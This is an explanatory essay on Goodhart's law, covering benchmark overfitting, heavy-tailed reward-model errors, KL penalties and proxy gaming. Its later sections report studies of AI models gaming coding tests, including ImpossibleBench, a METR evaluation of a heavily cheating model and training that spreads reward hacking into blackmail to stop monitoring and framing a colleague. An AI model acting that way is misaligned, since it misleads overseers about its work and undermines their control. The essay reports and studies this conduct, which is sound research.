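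A gain on held-out tasks doesn't always mean general improvement either. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 16 cases of harness tuning, including some on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The gains on ALFWorld's held-out tasks were large but came partly from a stronger model writing benchmark-specific recipes into the harness. Some recipes relied on exact wording, so a small change to an unfamiliar task could make them fail. Held-out tasks with the same wording wouldn't reveal this.

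Which part of the harness the search changes may also matter. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on 134 held-out ALFWorld tasks. Tuning the whole harness left the success rate at 64.2%, while tuning only the control rules, such as "don't repeat an action that did nothing", raised it to 76.1%. That was the best result of four separately tuned parts, so it probably overstates the true gain. A second run with twice the budget reached 72.4% on the same tasks.

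Agents that do machine-learning research have the same problem. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing an agent's final submission by its test score, instead of its validation score, raised the share of submissions that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this gap would exist without overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that got lucky on the test. The rest comes partly from agents reusing the validation set and partly from agents gaming the scores they report.

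Detailed feedback also weakens the Ladder's protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers leaderboards that score models on many criteria and let people weight those criteria differently. A model can then be the best in many ways, and each new record reveals something about the test. The number of test items needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, rather than with its logarithm. Controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks showed the weakness is real, but it is still unclear how often it affects ordinary development.

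One remedy, proposed in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), is to tell the agent only whether each change passed the test, and to divide the permitted chance of error among all the possible sequences of such decisions. Another is to judge the whole tuning procedure instead of a single winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly splits the test items in two, chooses a winner on one part, scores it on the other and averages the results. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks during tuning to discourage narrow solutions, then tests the result on five others. This seems the most useful precaution for someone whose real tasks will differ from the test.

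### Plans tuned to a simplified model

People can over-optimise a plan in much the same way if they search for the best solution to a simplified version of their problem. Suppose a traveller compares train journeys using only the timetable. The fastest journey allows three minutes for each of its two changes. A slower one allows 15 minutes for each and arrives 24 minutes later.

Suppose each train has a 30% chance of running more than three minutes late and a 2% chance of running more than 15 minutes late, and a missed connection adds an hour to the journey. Missed connections then add 36 minutes to the fast journey on average, but only about two minutes to the slow one. The slow journey therefore arrives about ten minutes earlier on average. In the timetable, waiting counts as wasted time, so comparing more journeys would tend to favour even tighter connections.

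The traveller could add delays to the model, or insist on at least ten minutes for each change. Stopping the search sooner might also be enough. A route often becomes the usual one because it has worked for many people, including in ways that nobody wrote down. A traveller who searches for a long time can end up far from that route and lose the benefit of their experience. Some of the effort would be better spent working out what the journey is for, since an hour's delay might matter far more before a wedding than before a holiday.

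### How far the analogy holds

According to the strong version of Goodhart's law, optimising a proxy efficiently enough makes performance on the true goal get much worse, rather than just level off. This rests on an analogy with overfitting. As a model trains, its performance on new data often improves for a while and then declines, even as it keeps improving on the training data. Similarly, schools that become very good at raising test scores might end up teaching less.

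Overfitting to a test can make performance on new data worse, but it doesn't have to. The coin-flip vote scored 71% on the test, yet its accuracy on new items was the same as before. On ImageNet, years of competition for higher scores improved performance on new images too. Giving a model more capacity doesn't always make it worse either. A curve with four adjustable parameters can't pass exactly through ten noisy points. A curve with ten parameters can, but it may swing wildly between them, while one with 10,000 may pass through every point and still be smooth.

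The analogy also fails because the two errors have different sources. Fresh items of the same kind can reveal overfitting to a test, but not a fixed fault in the proxy. A bigger timetable, for example, would still leave out delays. An education authority that writes new exam questions every year can stop pupils from succeeding by memorising old answers. But the new questions won't show whether schools have dropped everything the exam can't measure. To find that out, the authority would have to look at something else, such as how pupils do in later courses.

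Early stopping is also harder outside machine learning, where there is often no validation set that makes V easy to estimate after every round.

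## How large the proxy's errors can get

In the earlier example of selection bias, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options had a higher true value than the highest-scoring of ten, even though its score overstated that value by more. This depended on the errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If very large errors are more common, stronger selection can lose all the gains from milder selection.

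Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out which errors have this effect. In their simplest model, the error X is independent of the true goal V, so knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict how wrong its score will be. Optimising means discarding every option that scores below a threshold t and picking at random from the rest. Raising t increases the optimisation pressure, and they examined how this changes the average V of the remaining options.

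### The cheapest way to a high score

Suppose an option's score is V + X, where the true value V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. An option could score 10 with V = 0 and X = 10, or with V = 2 and X = 8. A V of 2 is about 7 times rarer than a V of 0, but an X of 8 is about 90 times as common as an X of 10, so the second combination is about 12 times as likely. It is also the most likely split, with V making up one fifth of the score. The shrinkage formula for selection bias gives the same fraction for the average V. This fraction is the same at every score, so V keeps rising on average as the score rises.

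Now suppose X follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that its variance is still 4. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For large x, that probability is about 1.7/x³. An X of 8 is only 2.3 times as common as an X of 10, which doesn't make up for the rarity of a V of 2. An option that scores 10 is therefore most likely to be nearly average with a huge error.

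The table compares the two kinds of error when we keep the same share of options.

| Share of options kept | Threshold with heavy-tailed errors | Average V, heavy-tailed errors | Average V, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 11 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 72 | 5 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 1 in 580 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.44 |
| 1 in 4,700 | 20 | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| 1 in 74,000 | 50 | 0.06 | 1.97 |

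The heavy-tailed proxy does better when we keep half of the options, because most of its errors are small. A trial at low optimisation pressure could therefore lead us to choose the proxy that fails when the pressure increases.

When V is N(0, 1), integration by parts gives a simple formula for these averages:

$$E[V\mid U\ge t]=\frac{\text{density of scores at }t}{\text{share of scores above }t}.$$

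The ratio on the right-hand side measures how quickly the scores thin out at t. With normal errors, the ratio keeps increasing with t, so V grows. With our heavy-tailed errors, it is roughly 3/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Exponential errors are the borderline case, where the ratio approaches a constant and V levels off.

Kwa and Thomas's general results have the same shape. V's average rises without limit if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, which requires a tail lighter than exponential. (V must have a finite mean and no upper bound.) V's average returns to where it started if two conditions hold. First, X must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it. Log-normal errors and power laws like the one above qualify. Second, V's tail must be thinner than X's by more than a factor of t. Formally,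 for some p > 1,

$$\frac{t^{\,p}\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)}\to 0.$$

Kwa and colleagues call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though the name overstates the harm. The search wastes effort and loses its earlier gain in V, but *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that, under independence, selecting for a high U never makes V worse on average than picking at random.

Capping the proxy's score can preserve the gain in average V. Suppose the heavy-tailed proxy in the table records every score above 2.5 as 2.5, and we choose at random among the options tied at the top. Average V then stays at about 0.83 however many more candidates we draw. But a cap can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose profits are themselves heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, the agent has no incentive to pay attention to huge gains and losses.

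### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between U and V among the top scorers in the same model. They call the effect weak if this correlation drops to about zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign regime and defined the weak and strong regimes by what happens to V itself.

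| Regime | As selection gets harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | V approaches its maximum, and U still predicts V among top scorers | V has a thicker power-law tail than X |
| Benign | V approaches its maximum, but U stops predicting V among top scorers | V and X both normal |
| Weak | Average V stays below some level short of its maximum | V between 0 and 1, exponential errors |
| Strong | Average V falls to its minimum | Large errors mostly on options with a low V |

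The benign regime can look like failure because the proxy correlates only weakly with the true value among high-scoring options. In the example with normal errors, the correlation between U and V is 0.45 across all options but only about 0.10 among those that score above 10. Yet those options have an average V of 2.09, compared with 0 overall. A team therefore needn't select less strongly just because its proxy no longer separates good candidates from very good ones.

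In the weak example, the size of the errors determines how much we can gain by selecting. If V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the exponential errors average 0.1, V levels off at 0.90. If they average 1, it levels off at 0.58, hardly better than the 0.50 we would get without selecting.

The two papers use "strong" differently. In our heavy-tailed example, V falls from 0.83 to 0.06 as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call that strong, because the extra optimisation does harm. By the 2025 definitions it is only weak, because V ends at its average, not its minimum.

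Heavy-tailed errors do little damage if V has an even heavier tail. If a few research projects are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one, an enormous score may well belong to one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when V and X both follow power laws and V's tail is heavier, the correlation between score and V among top scorers approaches 1.

An error with a thicker tail than V may still do no harm within the range of a real search. In one of their examples, the error has a much thicker tail than V but only 1/256 of its standard deviation, and it does harm only when selection reaches about one option in four million. They suggest a rough rule that the share of options kept should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. For a proxy whose correlation with V is 0.99, that means stopping at the top 14%. The rule can be far too cautious, since it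 would have stopped the search in their example at one in 256.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't help

Developers of language models already limit how far optimisation can go. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and its score is the proxy U. They then train the language model to maximise the average U minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. They hope the reward model is accurate near the base model's usual behaviour, so that staying close will keep the errors small.

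Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit does not cap a policy's score if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy by slightly raising the probability of the extremely rare outputs whose error exceeds a cut-off t. With the heavy-tailed errors from our example, suppose the policy raises their total probability to 10/t.

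| Cut-off t | New probability of errors above t | Gain in average U | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |

Raising the cut-off tenfold makes each exploit add ten times as much to U, so the policy can use it a tenth as often for the same average gain. The penalty falls almost as fast, because KL divergence averages over everything the policy does, and the last policy behaves as usual 99.9% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variance and V were still N(0, 1), a gain of 15 in average U would require a KL divergence of at least 22.5.

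Meanwhile V hardly changes, because a huge error doesn't make an answer more likely to be good. If V is N(0, 1), a KL divergence of 0.02 can't shift its average by more than 0.2 in either direction. So a tight KL limit prevents large losses in V when V is light-tailed, but a big rise in U under that limit isn't evidence that V has improved.

The theorem doesn't require V and X to be independent, and it covers language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. However, it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both U and the KL divergence would grow during training, which might still raise V. They are more worried about developers holding the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once U is large, the model can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and the easiest way to stay within the limit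 is to let ordinary answers get worse.

If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, the result reverses, and loosening the penalty raises V without limit. For moderately heavy tails, another kind of penalty can help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on the Rényi divergence, which reacts more strongly when rare outputs become much more common, rules out unbounded gains in U. The proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−xᵃ) for some positive a, so it doesn't cover power laws. (Limits based on the chi-squared divergence work in a similar way.)

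### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and also had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. In most cases, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Its scores on Llama's text showed no sign of a heavy tail, and this result matters more because nobody would start training from a model that writes random text.

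Random sampling rarely finds extremes, so they also used an automated search for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. With the same divergence, the policy could instead have restricted itself to the highest-scoring 1 in roughly 600,000 of Llama's own answers.

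*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found similar evidence for another reward model, using its scores for partial and complete answers to competition mathematics questions. In nine additional cases, chosen to check that two earlier examples weren't unusual, the full distribution of scores was lopsided with several peaks, but the top 20% closely fitted a normal curve.

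These tests are reassuring about the models and text they used, but they measured U, and the theory is about X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, since heavy tails in V and X would have to cancel out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think such cancellation may be common. For example, if an answer leads to a disaster but gets an ordinary score, V is hugely negative and U is not, so X must be huge, yet a histogram of scores wouldn't show it.

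### Errors that depend on the true value

Earlier experiments found that optimising too hard against small reward models makes answers worse. If errors are light-tailed and independent of V, optimising harder should keep improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of V.

The model's least plausible assumption is that the proxy's error is independent of the true goal. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar situations, and it may behave differently elsewhere. An experienced reviewer may judge ordinary research proposals well, with errors that look like noise. But if people write proposals to manipulate the reviewer, the errors are no longer noise, and they will probably be largest for proposals that couldn't have succeeded honestly.

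In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), researchers scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the means and variances suggested that incorrect ones may dominate the very highest scores.

Answers with higher scores can be less likely to be correct, even when the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers are equally common, that correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Then 62% of the answers that score above 1 are correct, but only 6% of those that score above 4 are.

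Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that errors are safe whenever they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Let V be N(0, 1). If V is between −1 and 1, let X be N(0, 4), and otherwise let X be zero. The only change from the first example is that the proxy is now perfectly accurate for the best and worst options. They state that V's average now tends to 0 as the threshold rises.

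The example is a good one, but that limit is wrong. For V between −1 and 1, the likelihood that an option has true value v and scores t is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2}-\frac{(t-v)^2}{8}\right).$$

Without the restriction on V, this would peak at v = t/5, as in the original example. When t is above 5, that peak falls outside the permitted range, so the most likely value of V is 1, the top of the range. As t rises, V concentrates closer to 1. An option with a V above 10 and no error would also score above 10, but such options are far rarer.

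| Threshold | Average V, independent errors | Average V, errors only when V is between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 10.02 | 0.91 |

So the gain doesn't vanish, but it can't exceed 1, whereas with independent errors it grows without limit. As the threshold rises, V's average reaches about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, falls to 0.32 at a threshold of 4, and then climbs again. The counterexample still shows that making the proxy more accurate for the best options can make the result of optimising it much worse. With independent errors, strong selection succeeds only because excellent options can be overrated as much as mediocre ones.

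A more alarming case has the same setup, except that errors occur only when V is between −3 and −2, which covers about 2% of options. The proxy is exactly right for the other 98%, and its correlation with V is 0.96. The top 1 in 700 options by score are excellent, with an average V of about 2.9. But among the top 1 in 300,000, the average V is about −1.6, because most of those options are terrible ones with large positive errors. This happens even though neither V nor the errors are heavy-tailed, and the errors average zero at every level of V.

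Majka and El-Mhamdi identify a kind of dependence that is much less dangerous. If V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for high thresholds

$$E[V\mid U>t]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t.$$

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between U and V. So if the proxy and the goal are positively correlated across ordinary options, V keeps rising under selection, even though X depends on V. In the variation above, U and V are not jointly normal, so we can't infer how they behave at the extremes from their correlation of 0.96.

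The results can be worse when the errors are also heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, V averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and options with lower V tend to have larger errors. With a fairly typical choice of parameters, V averages only about 0.0025 among options that score above 20. Here a lighter tail makes V fall faster, the reverse of what happens when the errors are independent of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that V can fall without limit when the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V.

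They also simulated a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the service has shown them. The proxy underestimated how strongly tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the version the proxy ranked first scored 986. The error came from a wrong assumption that mattered most for certain versions, including the one the proxy ranked first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real services.

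Whether a proxy is safe to optimise therefore depends on both how large its errors can get and which options can have the largest errors. If only poor options can have them, strong selection will tend to pick poor options, even when the errors have light tails.

### What finite data can reveal about a tail

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know in advance which regime applies, because developers can't write the true goal down as a formula and so can't work out the distribution of the error. They treat the strong regime as a plausible default and conclude that optimisation needs a firm limit. However, the lack of a formula doesn't seem to prevent developers from learning about the error, because people can often judge V for a particular answer without one. A sample of such judgements provides information about X, although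 it contains few extreme cases, or none.

The Hill estimator uses the largest observed values to estimate how quickly a distribution's tail shrinks. It divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If P(X > x) shrinks like x⁻ᵃ, this average estimates 1/a. With k = 50, the estimate is typically off by about 14%. A smaller k makes it noisier, but a larger k brings in ordinary values that don't follow the tail's pattern.

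Another method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with a fixed end point. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can give false positives when used to evaluate language models.

Many proxies also have a fixed range, which changes what "heavy-tailed" can mean. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of language models' mistakes on a scale with eight levels above zero. Because the scale has a maximum, the data can't show how a tail behaves at infinity. The study therefore uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that severe mistakes are more common than an exponential curve would predict, as they were for 17 of 21 models. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales scores to between 0 and 1, and uses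 the term to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Neither kind of heavy tail would show that the theorems about unbounded errors apply.

For a practical decision, it is often more useful to estimate how common disastrous errors could be, given how many options we have checked. Suppose experts assess V for 1,000 random outputs of the baseline and find none that the proxy badly overrates. We can then be 95% confident that such outputs make up less than 0.3% of everything the baseline produces. At a rate of 0.3%, a best-of-16 search would include at least one about 5% of the time, and a best-of-1,000 search about 95% of the time. So 1,000 clean checks are reasonable support for picking the best of 16, but almost none for picking the best of 1,000. Reducing the risk to 5% for a best-of-1,000 search would take about 58,000 clean checks.

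Checking the options that the search would choose takes much less work. Scoring with U takes little effort, so a team could score a million outputs, keep the top 1,000 and have experts assess 100 of those. Their average V directly estimates the result of that much selection, without assuming independence or a particular tail. The estimate can't be extended to stronger selection, though. In the example with a correlation of 0.96, checking the top 1 in 700 would have given an average of about 2.9, with little sign that the top 1 in 300,000 were mostly terrible.

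## Can the measure be cheated?

The figure of 58,000 clean checks applies only if the search picks from what the baseline already produces. People and AI agents who want a higher score can do things the baseline never did, and then even a million clean checks of the baseline would be little evidence against gaming. Whether gaming is possible depends on which candidates the search can reach and how those candidates can affect the measurement.

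### Lines and programs

Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is about as safe as optimisation gets. The candidates are all the lines y = a + bx, and the search looks for the a and b that minimise

$$S(a,b)=\sum_i\,(y_i-a-bx_i)^2.$$

S can't be cheated, because however hard a computer searches, it only chooses two numbers, the line's slope and intercept. These can't alter the data or the way S is calculated, so the only way to reduce S is to move the line closer to the points. People may still be misled if they extend the line far beyond the data or assume that changing x will change y.

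Now suppose the candidates are computer programs that predict y. A program could find the file that holds the true values and copy them, which would reduce S to zero. If it could also edit the scorer's records, it wouldn't need the true values. The data and the measure haven't changed, but the search can now reach programs that score perfectly without predicting y.

*When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023), a short essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes legibility as the main difference between safe and unsafe optimisation. If we understand the optimisation process, the metric and the set of candidates well enough, we can be justifiably confident about whether the optimisation is safe. Sometimes that means proving that the set contains no unsafe candidates, which should be possible for lines but not for recurrent neural networks, because they can implement arbitrary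 programs. The essay adds that it would probably be fine to let the public compete to submit the best line, because anyone can recalculate S and see which line wins, so a single honest participant would be enough.

The proof fails for arbitrary programs because some of them are harmful, so its conclusion would be false. But not every search over programs is dangerous. Picking the best of 16 programs written by an ordinary programmer may be safe, because the search is unlikely to find a harmful one. We can use the legibility criterion to determine when a guarantee is possible, but not how worried to be without one.

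### Paying for results

Businesses face the same problem when they pay people for a measurable outcome instead of for following instructions. StrivingForLegibility quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says paying for results works well when the customer can measure what they want soon and accurately. It also helps if the customer dislikes risk more than the supplier does, since the supplier will bear more of it. Paying for results is less useful when the customer can watch the work and knows what the supplier should be doing. Selling a house through an agent on commission fits these conditions quite well, because the homeowner cares mostly about the price and knows little about how to find buyers.

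A harder case is that of a company that wants an AI agent to fix faults in its billing software and accepts any fix that passes the tests. The company may understand in outline how the agent works, but it can't predict which fixes the agent will try. Its programmers can read the tests, but it is much harder to think of every wrong fix that would pass them, because the agent could make any change to any file it can edit. So nobody could be confident, just from understanding the agent and the tests, that the agent won't cheat. But the same is true of human programmers, and companies have employed them for decades.

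Hanson's conditions are partly met. The tests run quickly, and an AI agent doesn't need extra pay for taking on risk. The tests' accuracy is more doubtful, since maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified. The company's programmers can supervise work on a routine fault because they know what a good fix looks like. They don't know this for an obscure fault, which makes paying for results look more attractive but also makes a fake fix hardest to recognise.

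Employers seem to make the same choice. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* argues that firms assign tasks and monitor inputs when they know what workers should do, and delegate and pay for output when they are less certain. This may well be sensible, but it makes the quality of the output measure more important. Hanson's conditions therefore help in choosing between paying for results and supervising the work, but someone still has to find out how easily the measure can be gamed.

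Paying for results can be combined with telling people what to do and supervising them. StrivingForLegibility gives emergency medicine as an example of a field that relies on instructions and supervision, and England's four-hour target added payment by results. Hospitals gamed the target, but doctors still had professional duties and colleagues who could see what they did, which may partly explain why patients benefited anyway.

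### The record of harmless optimisation

People have used powerful optimisation methods for more than 70 years, mostly without harm, which is one reason to doubt that gaming is a serious danger. A linear program, for example, chooses the quantities that maximise one weighted total while keeping other weighted totals within limits. The mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve such problems in the late 1940s, and planners have put it to good use ever since.

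Dantzig also tried it on his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

On the optimistic reading, people usually try a new method on everything, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. Someone could have worried in 1950 that computers would make us neglect whatever we can't express in numbers, and that worry would have looked exaggerated for decades afterwards.

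This is a good argument against treating all optimisation as dangerous. However, the diet program didn't work well, and it was harmless only because Dantzig read its answer and saw that it was absurd before anyone acted on it. An AI agent may act before anyone has read its plan, and a fake software fix can look much more plausible than 500 gallons of vinegar. The record of linear programming is therefore most reassuring when someone who would recognise a bad answer reads it before it takes effect.

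### Tasks that only cheating can pass

It is usually hard to measure how often AI systems game a test, because a gamed solution can look like an honest one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass had to come from breaking the rules.

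The study used 349 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Each task had two versions, one with a single altered result and one with conflicting tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with an altered result. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although two newer Claude models did so less than an older one.

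These percentages don't measure how often the models game ordinary tasks, where honest work can pass. They are more useful for comparing precautions, and some simple precautions made a large difference.

| Precaution | Effect on gaming | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero | Models also solved fewer of the original tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Models could no longer pass by editing them | They could still write code that treated the test cases specially |
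| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests | o3 fell from over 85% to only 33% |
| Let the model stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% on SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests | Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less |

The first two precautions limit what the search can reach, so they work even on a model that ignores instructions, while the other two depend on how a particular model responds. Stricter wording also helped much less on the larger tasks. GPT-5 gamed 66% of the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests under the looser instructions and 54% under the strict ones.

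Letting models resubmit after a failure increased the optimisation pressure. It raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate of gaming on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%.

### One model, three estimates

Gaming can also make it impossible to tell how capable a system is. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time, called its "50% time horizon". The evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

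METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
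|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

None of the three rules is satisfactory. If we count cheating as failure, we underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. If we count it as success, we give the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Under all three rules, any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

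METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much models cheat. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

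METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, much of which was fairly overt. If a later model is caught cheating less often, it may be behaving better or it may have become better at avoiding detection. The drop is therefore good news only if the detector still works.

### When training rewards gaming

In the cases so far, the models could game a test, but nobody was training them on the result. Reinforcement learning on such a test can make a rare exploit common.

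Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could game. Its gaming rate on separate LiveCodeBench tasks from ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. They gave the same training to models that had first learned a set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, and those models still learned to game the coding tasks. The rules had some lasting effect, though, because the models gamed less than the original on single-question writing tasks, which were unlike the training tasks.

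Learning to game a test may also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the test. Researchers at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025, and Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced it independently with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to exploit them. They then measured its behaviour in other settings, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced and another where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misbehaviour increased as the model learned to game the tests, but did not increase in training runs where it never learned to do so.

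Both groups tested a mitigation called inoculation prompting. During training, the developers add an instruction saying that gaming is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to game, but it no longer has to break an instruction to do so, which may be why gaming doesn't lead to other misbehaviour. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained this way misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to game.

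They also tried to achieve this in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behaviour. The model's stated opinions changed as intended, but after it learned to game, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour, while the five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. So a model's stated agreement with a lesson is poor evidence that the lesson will control what it learns later.

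Inoculation prompting may not always help, and it may leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with such prompts behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. They trained the models on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

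Inoculation prompting also doesn't improve the proxy. A model that games its coding tests still produces bad code, even if it doesn't become deceitful elsewhere. In Jose and Stastny's comparison runs, which used the same problems with the loopholes closed, the model neither learned to game the tests nor became more prone to misbehave. Closing the loopholes is therefore the better remedy whenever someone can find them. It is uncertain how far any of this applies outside programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a small test environment for studying how gaming emerges, calls the spread of gaming beyond code an open question.

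### Would a better grader solve the problem?

Flattery and long answers don't sway the results of automatic checkers, such as software tests or a program that compares answers in mathematics. But these checkers usually check only a small part of what we want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. It distinguishes four kinds of gaming: exploiting superficial features such as length, skipping the real work, exploiting a judge's weaknesses, and interfering with the tests or records. An exact checker mainly prevents the first kind. Locking the test files helps with the last, but it won't stop a model from guessing.

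Where no exact checker exists, developers often ask another language model to judge the work. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a judge wrongly passes an AI agent's failed attempts at customer-service tasks. The rate was 17.3% with a general set of criteria and 11.5% with criteria developed from earlier attempts whose outcomes were known. The improvement comes from only three cases, and if the two sets of criteria were equally good, all three would favour the same set a quarter of the time.

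Even if the judge passes all correct work, the share of accepted work that is wrong also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Either rate may therefore be less tolerable than it sounds.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Wrong work among passes, at 17.3% | Wrong work among passes, at 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 41% | 32% |
| 5% | 77% | 69% |

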